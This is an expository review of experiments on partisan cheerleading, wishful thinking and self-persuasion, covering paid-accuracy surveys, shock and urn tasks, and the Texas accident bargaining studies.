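In 1988, the American National Election Study asked people whether unemployment had improved since 1980, the year before the Republican Ronald Reagan took office. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) consider two explanations for such gaps. The Democrats may have sincerely believed that unemployment had not fallen. Or they may have known that it had, or been able to work it out, and given an answer they liked better. Researchers often call the second cheerleading. It makes survey answers inaccurate, but it isn't evidence of how well calibrated people's beliefs are.

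Prior and colleagues ran experiments in two national surveys, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked for five facts about current conditions, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. Some respondents could earn $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Another group in 2008 got no money but read an appeal that said it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. Short time limits made it hard to look up the answers.

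Because George W. Bush was president, errors that made conditions look better than they were favoured the Republicans, and most errors in the other direction favoured the Democrats. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Across both surveys, bias was 11.5 points without an incentive and 6.1 points when respondents were paid for correct answers. The 2008 figures also allow a comparison with the appeal.

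| Answers in the 2008 survey (%) | No incentive | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flattering own party | 38.3 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| Correct | 33.2 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Wrong, unflattering to own party | 28.4 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Bias (first row minus third, before rounding) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

A one-sentence appeal on the screen reduced bias as well as money did, which is hard to explain if partisans firmly believed their false answers. But the appeal hardly increased the share of correct answers. Bias fell by about two-thirds mostly because people replaced wrong answers that flattered their party with wrong answers that didn't. These estimates are rough because each group in the table had only 200 to 250 people.

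The incentives made no difference to respondents who knew little about politics. Without an incentive, respondents who knew more gave more biased answers, but this relationship disappeared with an incentive. Prior and colleagues conclude that knowledgeable partisans had the facts, or could infer them, but were more eager to give answers that suited their party. Half of the 2008 sample got questions that named President Bush. The incentives had about half as much effect on this group, although the difference could be due to chance.

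In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) report two experiments, one in a 2008 survey and one with online workers in 2012. In both, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, some people could also earn money by answering "don't know", which narrowed the gap further. Many partisans evidently realised that they didn't know the answer, even though they had been choosing one that suited their side.

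When a survey requires people to choose an answer but doesn't record how confident they are, partisan disagreement doesn't show that they are poorly calibrated. Suppose every Democrat and every Republican gives a 50% chance to the claim that inflation rose under a Republican president. If each picks the answer that suits their party, the survey will show complete disagreement, even though both groups have the same belief and everyone could be perfectly calibrated.

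Payments also reduce bias in judgments about news. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans decided whether political headlines were true, and a bonus of up to $1 for correct answers cut partisan bias by about 30%. Accuracy improved only slightly, from 10.4 to 11.0 correct answers out of 16 in the first experiment. Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party, which people accepted 38% of the time without the bonus and 52% with it. The bonus had no clear effect on belief in false headlines.

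The second of these experiments added a stake closer to advocacy. Some participants could earn money by predicting which headlines members of their own party would like, as people do when they seek approval on social media. Participants with both this incentive and the accuracy bonus were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those with only the accuracy bonus. Thinking about what one's allies want to hear seems to undo some of the benefit of trying to be accurate.

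### Claims that people have never heard before

The unemployment rate appears in the news every month, so partisans may know it and choose not to say it. People are less likely to know the truth about a new claim. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested whether payment still reduces bias about such claims. They took 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, which few people outside the field would know, and summarised each in a tweet-length message. They altered half the messages to contradict the findings. Across three experiments, 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans judged whether the messages were true.

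In the first experiment, participants in one group gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Their bias, measured by how much more often they accepted messages as true when the messages suited their ideology, was 33.5% smaller than in a group that received a flat fee. Stein and colleagues then raised the amount to $1.50, so a correct judgment left people $3 better off than a wrong one. The larger sum worked no better, reducing bias by 21.6%.

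| Type of message | Flat fee | $1.50 gained or lost per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits the reader's ideology | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| True, conflicts with it | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| False, suits it | 51.2 | 44.8 |
| False, conflicts with it | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Even when paid for correct answers, people accepted false messages that suited them more often than true ones that didn't. If the four types of message (true or false, suiting them or not) were equally common, the payment raised the share of correct judgments only from about 56% to 59%. Stein and colleagues calculate that the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each, or 57% of their bonus.

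People might have been unsure about most messages and used ideology to decide when a message seemed about as likely to be true as false. The third experiment tested this by varying the payoffs for accepting a message. Participants who rejected a message neither gained nor lost money. In one group, accepting a true message earned $1.50 and accepting a false one lost 50 cents, so participants could expect to gain by accepting any message they thought was more than 25% likely to be true. In another group, accepting a true message earned 50 cents and accepting a false one lost $1.50, which raised that threshold to 75%. If people had been using ideology only when they were unsure, participants in the second group should have rejected most of the messages they were unsure about, and most of the bias should have disappeared.

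Compared with a flat fee, the strict payments reduced bias by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones, while the lenient payments reduced it by 27% and 36%. Some people had therefore been guessing, but most of the bias remained even when guessing was a bad bet. Stein and colleagues conclude that participants were often confident in their mistaken judgments. This is stronger evidence of miscalibration than the surveys of familiar facts provide, where many partisans admitted that they didn't know when they were paid to do so.

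These results suggest that payment works best when people already have the correct answer in memory. Someone who has heard the unemployment rate can recall it when given a reason to try. For an unfamiliar finding, such as one about migrants and crime, people have only their general view of the world to go on, and that view differs between left and right. Payment gives them a reason to consult it carefully, but no way to find out that it is wrong. This would also explain why the incentives in Prior and colleagues' surveys affected only the people who knew more about politics.

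The experiments on familiar and unfamiliar claims differ in many other ways, which weakens the comparison between them. Stein and colleagues studied online workers, who don't represent the American public, and judged truth by published findings, which can be wrong or out of date. One message about a fall in the number of undocumented migrants had been true some years earlier, but the trend had since changed. Such mistakes affect how many judgments count as correct more than they affect the measured difference between liberals and conservatives.

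Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, surveyed people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. Their quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality and science was much harder than those in earlier research, and the answers leaned more strongly towards people's existing views. Cefala and colleagues infer that harder topics produce more motivated reasoning. However, they measure motivated reasoning by how much more often people answer correctly when the truth agrees with their views than when it doesn't. People with no wish for either answer would show the same difference if they relied on their existing views when they didn't know the facts, which would happen more often on a harder quiz.

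### What payment changes

Paying people could change their answers in at least three ways. It could make them more willing to say what they already believe, make them think harder before answering, or change the belief itself. There is clearer evidence for the first two. Prior and colleagues' short appeal contained no information about the economy, so it can't have taught anyone the unemployment rate. The large bonus in Nairobi did make people think for longer, but their answers improved little.

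The line between an insincere answer and a sincere one can be unclear. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and reasons that it must be high because a Republican is president. This person is neither hiding a known fact nor reporting a settled belief. Given a reason to be accurate, the same person might notice that the inference is poor and try another. Prior and colleagues call this bias motivated responding, because it arises while people are answering. They distinguish it from motivated processing, in which people dismiss unwelcome information when they first encounter it. Paying people for correct answers can reduce motivated responding, but it usually comes too late to affect motivated processing.

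Payment can also produce a new kind of insincere answer, because participants who want the money may report what they think the fact-checkers or social scientists believe instead of their own opinion. Stein and colleagues therefore regard the partisan differences that remain under payment as a minimum. Appeals to accuracy without payment reduce this problem because they give people no financial reason to guess what the researchers want. Such appeals reduced bias in Prior and colleagues' surveys. In the headline experiments, they made people more likely to believe true news that suited the other party, though payment had a larger effect.

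Researchers still disagree about how much of the partisan gap is insincere. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes research in the *American Journal of Political Science* that found the disagreements mostly genuine. The insincere share probably depends on the questions. The experiments with familiar economic and political facts suggest that a small payment removes around half of the gap, while 66% to 78% of it remained on Stein and colleagues' unfamiliar claims.

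Even if much of the gap comes from insincere answers, those answers may still matter. In an early version of their paper, Bullock and colleagues suggested that worries about voters living in different realities were overstated. Econlib (2013) replied that real elections resemble the unpaid condition, because a single vote almost never decides the result. A voter who knows that unemployment has fallen, but enjoys denying it, loses nothing by voting as if it had risen. Caplan makes the same argument about tariffs.

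In a 2018 study, the economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews paid Americans for correct answers to politically charged factual questions. The payment depended either on a person's own answer or on a group's majority vote. People gave more partisan answers when they voted. Voters earned more if their group was right, but each had only a small chance of changing the group's answer. The size of the benefit from a correct answer therefore matters less than whether a person's own answer can secure it. For example, a cashier has much more at stake in minimum wage policy than in a $1 survey question, but may have a stronger incentive to be accurate in the survey.

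### Motivated reasoning or different priors

The bias that remains when people are paid for correct answers looks like motivated reasoning, but people with no motive to believe either answer could show it too. Suppose a news source is equally likely to always tell the truth or always state the opposite, and it reports that a minimum wage rise has reduced employment. A restaurant owner who already thought this 80% likely should now be 80% sure that the source is truthful, while a cashier who thought it 20% likely should be only 20% sure. Both have reasoned correctly from their priors, but to a researcher who doesn't know those priors, each appears to trust only the news that suits them.

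In *The Fake News Effect*, Michael Thaler (2022) removed this problem by testing each person on claims they thought were equally likely to be true or false. About 1,000 Americans first answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change, giving the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that said whether the true answer was above or below their number, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

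The message gives no evidence about which source sent it. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their estimate should expect the truthful source to send "above" half the time. They should expect the same of the false source, which sends "above" whenever the answer is below. A person who reasons correctly should therefore trust both messages equally, whatever their politics or usual news sources.

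Participants judged messages that favoured their party to be 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that favoured the other party. The effect was larger among stronger partisans and clear on eight of the nine political topics. If people started at 50% and moved equally far in both directions, they were at about 54.5% after welcome messages and 45.5% after unwelcome ones. This is equivalent to treating a welcome message as weak evidence that its source was truthful, multiplying the odds by 1.2. Mayraz's theory of desires as evidence predicts this pattern.

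The bias on each message was modest, but Thaler also found signs that it affects calibration. People trusted false messages that reinforced their existing errors more than true messages that would have corrected them, though only on topics where they had a motive. When people gave ranges they thought were 50% likely to contain the true answer, the ranges contained it less than half the time, and stronger partisans did worse.

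This design depends on people reporting their midpoint honestly. If a Republican privately expects a higher crime figure than the one he states, he is right to think that a message is probably true when it puts the answer above his stated figure. Thaler considered whether people had misreported their midpoints or misunderstood the two sources, and concluded that neither was likely to explain the results. The main findings also held in a new sample a year later.

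Another way to rule out different priors is to assign people a side at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment that the psychologist Tyler Hubeny and colleagues published in 2026. More than 600 Americans took a fake personality test that appeared to place them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged claims such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece." Because the teams were actually random, neither should have known more than the other about either country.

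People still accepted statements that favoured their own team more readily. Hubeny and colleagues separated how well people distinguished true statements from false ones, which is similar to resolution, from how willing they were to call any statement true. Team membership affected the willingness, and this kind of bias damages calibration without changing resolution. Because the teams were random, the result shows that being on a side can bias answers without any difference in knowledge. It doesn't show that all of the bias is sincere, since someone merely cheering for Spain would also call flattering statements true.

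Other experiments favour the explanation from priors. In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) had 3,206 Americans judge the accuracy of non-political headlines, such as one about a cardiologist's opinion of the keto diet. Participants then saw a rating from either a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump, and could revise their own. The rating they saw always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so following it was always the best choice. The most participants could earn for their final answer was either 1 cent or $10.

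Republicans followed advice from both parties about equally. Democrats gave less weight to a Republican's advice, and they discounted it just as much when offered $10 for accuracy as when offered 1 cent. If they had discounted it because they disliked agreeing with Republicans, the larger sum should have led them to follow it more. Instead, they appear to have believed that Democrats were better at the task. They said so when asked, and offering them $10 for an accurate answer to that question didn't change what they said. In fact, the two parties were about equally accurate.

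Participants readily revised this belief when given evidence. Zhang and Rand told some of them that members of the opposing party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons. On average, these participants became about 19 percentage points more favourable to the other party, while those told the same about their own party moved about 12 points in its favour. People determined to look down on their opponents would probably not have accepted unwelcome news so easily.

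But higher stakes can fail to reduce bias even when reasoning is motivated. The failure is evidence against the idea that people knowingly give up money for a pleasant answer, though it is consistent with Mayraz's theory, in which a wish changes what a person sincerely believes and a larger payment has no effect unless there is more to learn. The Democrats could have formed their low opinion of Republicans' judgment partly because they enjoyed it, long before the experiment began. Zhang and Rand acknowledge that their results don't settle how the beliefs arose, and that $10 may not have been enough to overcome people's preferences.

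Feedback may do more than money to correct such beliefs. In three experiments in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), people repeatedly received messages from sources in their own party and the other party, and learned afterwards whether each message was right. At first they relied more on their own side. With more feedback, this bias shrank or even reversed, and supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever sources had been accurate. This happened with both political and neutral content, and paying people for accuracy made no difference to how they learned. They learned less well when it was harder to tell how reliable a source was. Reliability is usually hard to judge on contested questions, where a restaurant owner and a cashier may follow different sources for decades without finding out which was right.

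## Experiments in which people want one answer to be true

A woman who drinks five cups of coffee a day has something to lose if caffeine is bad for women, which gives her an outcome stake. Most partisans have no such stake in the unemployment rate, because they gain nothing personally if it turns out to be low. Psychologists first studied people who already had outcome stakes. Economists later created stakes in the laboratory with electric shocks and money, and tested whether people still leaned towards the answer they wanted when they were paid for accuracy.

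### Unwelcome news about health

In 1987, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference alone would prove little, because heavy consumers may already have thought caffeine harmless. The same problem affects a 1965 finding that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers. Kunda therefore also compared heavy and light consumers among the men, who presumably had similar views about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, and found no such difference. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

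Kunda's comparison still assumes that men and women who drank the same amount of coffee started with the same views. Researchers can avoid this assumption by changing how defensive people feel. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) describes an experiment in which 84 coffee drinkers and non-drinkers read about health problems linked to caffeine. The researchers varied whether people first did a self-affirmation exercise, usually reflecting on something they value about themselves. Earlier research had found that such exercises make people less defensive about threatening health information. The exercise doesn't teach people anything about caffeine, so if it makes coffee drinkers more receptive, their resistance can't have come only from what they already knew.

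The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. In one of their 1992 experiments, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes another experiment, in which people put saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. People who got the unwelcome result examined it harder before accepting it.

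Examining bad news more closely than good news may be rational. Kunda made this point about two earlier experiments with a fictitious enzyme deficiency, in which people who tested positive rated the test as less accurate than people who tested negative did. Students tend to assume that they are healthier than average, and that prior belief alone could explain why those who tested positive doubted the test.

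Extra checking can make people more accurate overall while biasing what they believe. Suppose a test for a deficiency is wrong 10% of the time, and people repeat it once after bad news but never after good news. If the two results differ, they believe the good one. If the two tests' errors are independent, a person with the deficiency has a 19% chance of wrongly concluding that they are healthy, up from 10%. A healthy person's chance of a false alarm falls from 10% to 1%. If 5% of people have the deficiency, the share of people who reach the wrong answer falls from 10% to about 2%, even though nearly twice as many people with the deficiency miss their diagnosis.

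Random assignment deals with the problem of prior beliefs better. In 1989, Klein and Kunda told people that a man would be either their partner or their opponent in a quiz, then had them watch him answer a sample of history questions perfectly. People who expected him to be their partner rated him as better at history. Those who expected to play against him thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it, both of which made his score less impressive. But even they rated him above average, so wanting a weak opponent changed how they explained his perfect score, but they didn't dismiss it.

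### Five experiments with shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on 1,714 people that combined random assignment with payment for accuracy. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw striped patterns for 150 milliseconds each and had to say whether each one tilted left or right. Before each pattern appeared, they learned which tilt could lead to an electric shock. If the pattern had that tilt, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. If it tilted the other way, there was no chance of one. Each person had helped set the strength of the shocks so that they were painful but bearable.

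People's answers had no effect on whether they got a shock, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible. But someone who feared a shock might feel better believing they had seen the safe pattern. They would then make more mistakes on dangerous patterns and fewer on safe ones. Engelmann and colleagues therefore measured wishful thinking as the percentage of safe patterns people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous patterns they identified correctly. Each tilt was dangerous in some rounds and safe in others, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a difference.

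In the first experiment, people correctly identified 72.3% of safe patterns and 68.6% of dangerous ones. The later experiments were online and used money instead of shocks.

| Experiment | People | What they judged | What they could lose | Bonus for accuracy | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
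| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Tilt of one pattern | £0.50, or the chance to gain £0.50 | £1 | About 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

Across all participants in the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% on safe patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat cut people's advantage over guessing by almost a third. In the first experiment, people also reported their confidence, under payment rules that rewarded honesty, and it shifted by about as much as their answers did. On average, they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. This is direct evidence that an outcome stake can worsen calibration, although the overall error was small.

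Fear reduced accuracy most on hard patterns. If it had simply distracted people, it should have reduced accuracy most on easy ones, where they had the most accuracy to lose. Experiments 2 and 4 also included rounds with no possible loss, and accuracy in these rounds was lower than on safe patterns but higher than on dangerous ones. The threat must therefore have improved people's answers on safe patterns as well as worsening them on dangerous ones, so it barely affected overall accuracy. A study that only counted correct answers would have found little effect.

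People might also have believed that their answers could prevent the losses. Engelmann and colleagues asked about this in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, and 81% of people correctly said that only the pattern mattered. These people showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking, compared with 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Individuals differed widely from the average. Most showed some wishful thinking, but others saw danger too often. These tendencies were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's wishful thinking in one half of the rounds and in the other. A single correction applied to everyone with the same stake would therefore make some people's judgments worse.

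### Why ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias

Wishful thinking was stronger on harder patterns in all of the first four experiments. In the experiment with shocks, it was about 2.5 points on the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points on the hardest. People who have clearly seen a pattern tilt left can't easily persuade themselves that it tilted right. This difficulty fits Kunda's argument that people need to be able to justify the conclusion they want. It also gives people who fear an answer a reason to avoid precise information, as some people at risk of a disease do when they decline a test.

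Earlier experiments on other kinds of motivated belief also found more bias where the evidence was more ambiguous. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes an exception, a 2025 experiment in which Hu and Papadokonstantaki gave people feedback on a question that affected their self-image. The difference between people's responses to good and bad news was largest when they knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and it disappeared when the accuracy was ambiguous. People who don't know how far to trust a source may respond weakly to everything it tells them, which leaves less room for their wishes to bias the response. Ambiguity about what the evidence shows may therefore have a different effect from ambiguity about who to trust. Contested questions usually involve both, and a briefly flashed pattern is a better model of ambiguity about the evidence.

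### Why larger bonuses rarely helped

Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the consequences of being wrong. If so, a large enough bonus for accuracy should reduce wishful thinking. In 1990, Kunda suggested that such a bonus might increase it instead, because people with more to lose might work harder to justify the belief they want. She knew of no serious attempt to test this.

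Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus by a factor of 20 in the first experiment, 80 in the second and 200 in the third and fourth. In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with the small bonus and 17.0 with the large one. The first and third experiments also showed no clear change in either direction. People took longer to answer when the bonus was large, which shows they had noticed the money. In the later experiments, they also reported concentrating harder. But in the first three experiments, the extra effort didn't make them more accurate, because the pattern had already disappeared and they couldn't look at it again.

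In the second experiment, with £8 at stake for a correct answer, people were right 71.2% of the time when they couldn't lose anything, but only 60.3% of the time when they saw a dangerous pattern. The bias cost them an expected 87 pence, roughly what they would have earned from ten minutes' work on the same website.

In the fourth experiment, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them to get a better answer. The large bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points but didn't clearly reduce wishful thinking across the whole group. More than half said they never counted, and the bonus made no clear difference to their wishful thinking. It did reduce wishful thinking among the 38% who sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking with either bonus.

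Bonuses seem to reduce bias by getting people to collect better evidence, which Mayraz's theory of desires as evidence predicts. This explanation has weaker support than wishful thinking itself, because people chose whether to count, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in other ways.

The size of the threatened loss made little difference either. People felt more anxious about losing £5 than 10 pence, but their wishful thinking was only 2.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves without effort, but only up to a limit set by the evidence. If so, a threatened loss of any size would be enough to cause bias.

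According to Engelmann and colleagues' review, most other experiments also found that bonuses for accuracy did not eliminate wishful thinking. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions about their team, and the fans remained too optimistic. Lench and Ditto (2008) found that payment had no effect on people's optimism about bad events in their own lives. But Zimmermann (2020) found that incentives can reduce motivated errors in memory. People in that experiment could get better evidence by searching their memories. Payment similarly helps partisans recall familiar political facts.

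Fans also find it easy to explain away evidence against their team. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, fans of a losing team became less confident that it would win a rematch, unless someone reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. The reminder hardly affected the winning team's fans. Kunda noted, though, that rival fans may also have started with different beliefs about how good the teams were.

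### The dispute over gains

Earlier laboratory studies had found much less wishful thinking, and nearly all of those studies concerned things people hoped to gain. In a 1951 experiment, children guessed whether the next card from a pack would be a picture card. They knew how many pictures the pack contained, but more of them guessed "picture" when a picture would win them a point than when it would lose them one. However, a child who thinks the chance is 50% may simply pick the happier answer, as may a partisan who is unsure of a fact. Kunda suggested that people may also agree on a figure such as 60% but interpret it as "slightly likely" or "quite likely", depending on what they want.

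Guesses are weaker evidence about calibration than stated probabilities. According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found wishful thinking in people's predictions but not in their confidence or stated probabilities.

Economists who created stakes with money also got mixed results. Mayraz found that people given a random stake in an outcome thought the profitable outcome more likely, especially when they were less certain. But when Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate this result in 2022, they found that people leaned towards pessimism instead. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Barron (2021) gave people good and bad news about their chances of winning money, and found that they responded about equally to both. In a 2017 experiment by Charness and Dave, people who stood to gain from a particular answer revised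 their beliefs more accurately overall than people who didn't.

These results are less relevant to contested questions than they look. Qiao points out that Barron, like Charness and Dave, told people exactly how the evidence related to the truth. People could then calculate the correct response to each piece of news, which left little of the ambiguity that seems to make wishful thinking easier. People don't have that information about contested questions. A restaurant owner, for example, doesn't know the error rate of minimum wage studies.

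Engelmann and colleagues compared gains with losses in their fifth experiment. Half of the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time a particular pattern appeared, while the rest gained 50 pence each time. Over 32 rounds, both groups could expect to finish with £8, and only the description differed. People facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. Those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points the other way, failing more often to recognise the pattern that would earn them money. People facing losses reported more anxiety and those hoping for gains more excitement, which suggests that fear drives wishful thinking more strongly than hope does.

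Another explanation is that people hoping for gains were insuring themselves by saying they didn't see the winning pattern. If they were right, they missed the gain but might receive the accuracy bonus as compensation. The pessimism was smaller, and could have been due to chance, among people who described themselves as risk-seeking and so had less reason to want insurance. If insurance explains the pessimism, it could be hiding some wishful thinking about gains. The same motive should affect people facing losses, though perhaps less obviously, so it may have hidden some of their wishful thinking too.

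Wishful thinking has solid support when people face a possible loss, although much of the evidence comes from one research team and from tasks in which people judged patterns and dots. When people face a possible gain, the average effect is close to zero or depends on the task. This difference matters outside the laboratory because people can often see the same stake as a gain or a loss. A cashier may think of a higher minimum wage as a chance of better pay or as a threat to their current job.

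### When rival explanations fit the same evidence

The average bias can be close to zero even when a few people are strongly biased. Qiao looked for such people in an experiment with 193 students at Purdue University. In each round, the students saw two carts, each holding an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. In most rounds, all four urns contained different mixes of purple and orange balls. The computer secretly chose X or Y, chose a cart by tossing a coin, and drew a ball from that cart's urn with the chosen letter. The students saw the ball's colour and stated the probability that the urn was X, and they could win a prize for accuracy. In half of the rounds, they also earned the same small sum whichever letter was chosen, while in the other half they earned about 13 cents more if it was X.

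The carts represent rival explanations of the same evidence. In one version, X and Y were equally likely. In the first cart, 70% of the balls in X and 25% of those in Y were purple. In the second, the figures were 35% and 85%. A purple ball is therefore evidence for X if it came from the first cart and for Y if it came from the second.

A person who reasons correctly considers both carts and gives X a 49% chance. Others consider only the cart more likely to produce a purple ball. Half of each cart's draws come from X and half from Y, so the chance of a purple ball is 47.5% for the first cart and 60% for the second. These people therefore rely on the second cart and give X a 29% chance.

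Qiao's model treats a wish for X as extra weight in favour of X. The wish changes the answer each cart leads to. It also makes the first cart seem to fit the evidence better, because that cart links purple balls with X. The table applies the model to this example.

| How much the wish multiplies the odds of X | Belief in X, using both carts | Belief in X, using only the best-fitting cart |
|---|---|---|
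| 1 (no preference) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.8 | 63% | 83% |

A slightly stronger wish always moves belief slightly in someone who uses both carts, but it can make someone who uses only one switch to the other and more than double the probability they state.

On average, the extra 13 cents raised students' belief in X by 1.7 percentage points. Qiao classified the students by how they had answered when they had no reason to prefer X. The beliefs of the 132 who seemed to use both carts shifted by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The beliefs of the 33 who seemed to use only the best-fitting cart shifted by 8.4 points. The other 28 students had mostly ignored the ball. In one version of the task, seven students had answered much as someone using only the best-fitting cart would. Once they could earn more from X, six of them switched to answers close to those the other cart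 implied.

The size of the effect among these students is uncertain. A different classification, which put 63 students in the best-fit group, reduced it to 4.9 points, still clearly larger than the effect among those who used both carts. The model also predicts a larger effect when the two explanations fit almost equally well. The effect was larger in those cases, but the difference could have been due to chance. Qiao recorded only the students' beliefs, so the experiment can't show directly how often they switched explanations.

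Students in the best-fit group also gave more extreme probabilities when they had no stake. Their answers averaged 29 points from 50%, compared with 16 for those who used both carts. This way of reasoning may be more common than Qiao's experiment suggests. In a similar experiment in 2025, Aina and Schneider showed people what each explanation implied, and the most common approach was to rely entirely on the explanation that fitted best.

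Questions are often contested largely because the evidence has rival explanations. If fast-food employment falls after a minimum wage rise, the higher wage may have cost jobs, or people may have been leaving the state anyway. Someone who gives some weight to both explanations will probably reach a moderate view that depends little on their interests, but someone who adopts whichever seems to fit best may choose between them because of a slight preference. A restaurant owner and a cashier who both reason in the second way could look at the same figures and reach confident, opposite conclusions, each sincerely believing they had followed the evidence. Telling them about the other explanation might not help, because Qiao's students had both carts in front of them in every round.

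## Experiments in which people must argue for one side

Lawyers, lobbyists and sales staff have to convince other people, unlike participants in the experiments with shocks and urns, and a client or employer usually decides which side they argue for. Self-persuasion means coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. Researchers test for it by assigning people to sides at random. If people on opposite sides then disagree about the facts, their prior beliefs can't explain the disagreement.

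### The Texas accident case

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. People worked in pairs, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that a judge had read them too and decided how much the driver should pay. Before negotiating, each person predicted the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000 of it.

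The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to them. Each five-minute round without a deal added $5,000 to each side's legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560, and each side owed $25,000 in fees. The motorcyclist would then gain only $5,560 and the driver would lose $55,560, so both would have done better with almost any early settlement between those figures. Besides the small bonus, people had another reason to predict the award well, because misjudging it could lead them to turn down a good offer.

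People's predictions leaned towards their own side. In a 1993 experiment with 160 people, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher, on average, than those playing the driver. Both groups were predicting the same number from the same pages, so at least one group was biased. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports this figure in its review of similar experiments.

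Pairs who disagreed more about how much the judge would award were less likely to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated the experiment with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. The motorcyclist's prediction was on average $6,562 higher than the driver's in the 39 pairs that settled, and $41,800 higher in the 10 that didn't.

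A gap that large leaves the two sides little room to settle. Someone playing the motorcyclist should accept any offer above the award they expect minus the $25,000 in fees they would avoid. Someone playing the driver should be willing to pay up to the award they expect plus $25,000. If they expect the same award, any settlement within a $50,000 range suits both, and a gap between their predictions shrinks that range. A gap of $6,562 leaves about $43,000, while a gap of $41,800 leaves about $8,000. One failed round eliminates that smaller range, because the pair have then spent $10,000 in fees that no settlement can save.

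This doesn't prove that biased predictions cause negotiations to fail, because stubborn people might both predict awards that suit them and refuse to compromise. To deal with this, the 1995 experiment told some people their roles before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. The second group had no side when they predicted, so any gap between the predictions in a pair could only be due to chance. By Schwardmann and colleagues' figures, learning the role first widened the gap in predictions by $25,491, and the gap between what the two sides considered a fair settlement by $26,031. It also made pairs less likely to settle. The economist David Autor points out in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that the timing no longer seemed to affect settlement once the gaps in people's judgments were taken into account, as one would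 expect if it affected settlement by changing those judgments.

The original experiment had only 94 participants, so its estimates are probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found effects about half as large. The effect on predictions fell from 0.93 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the effect on judgments of fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

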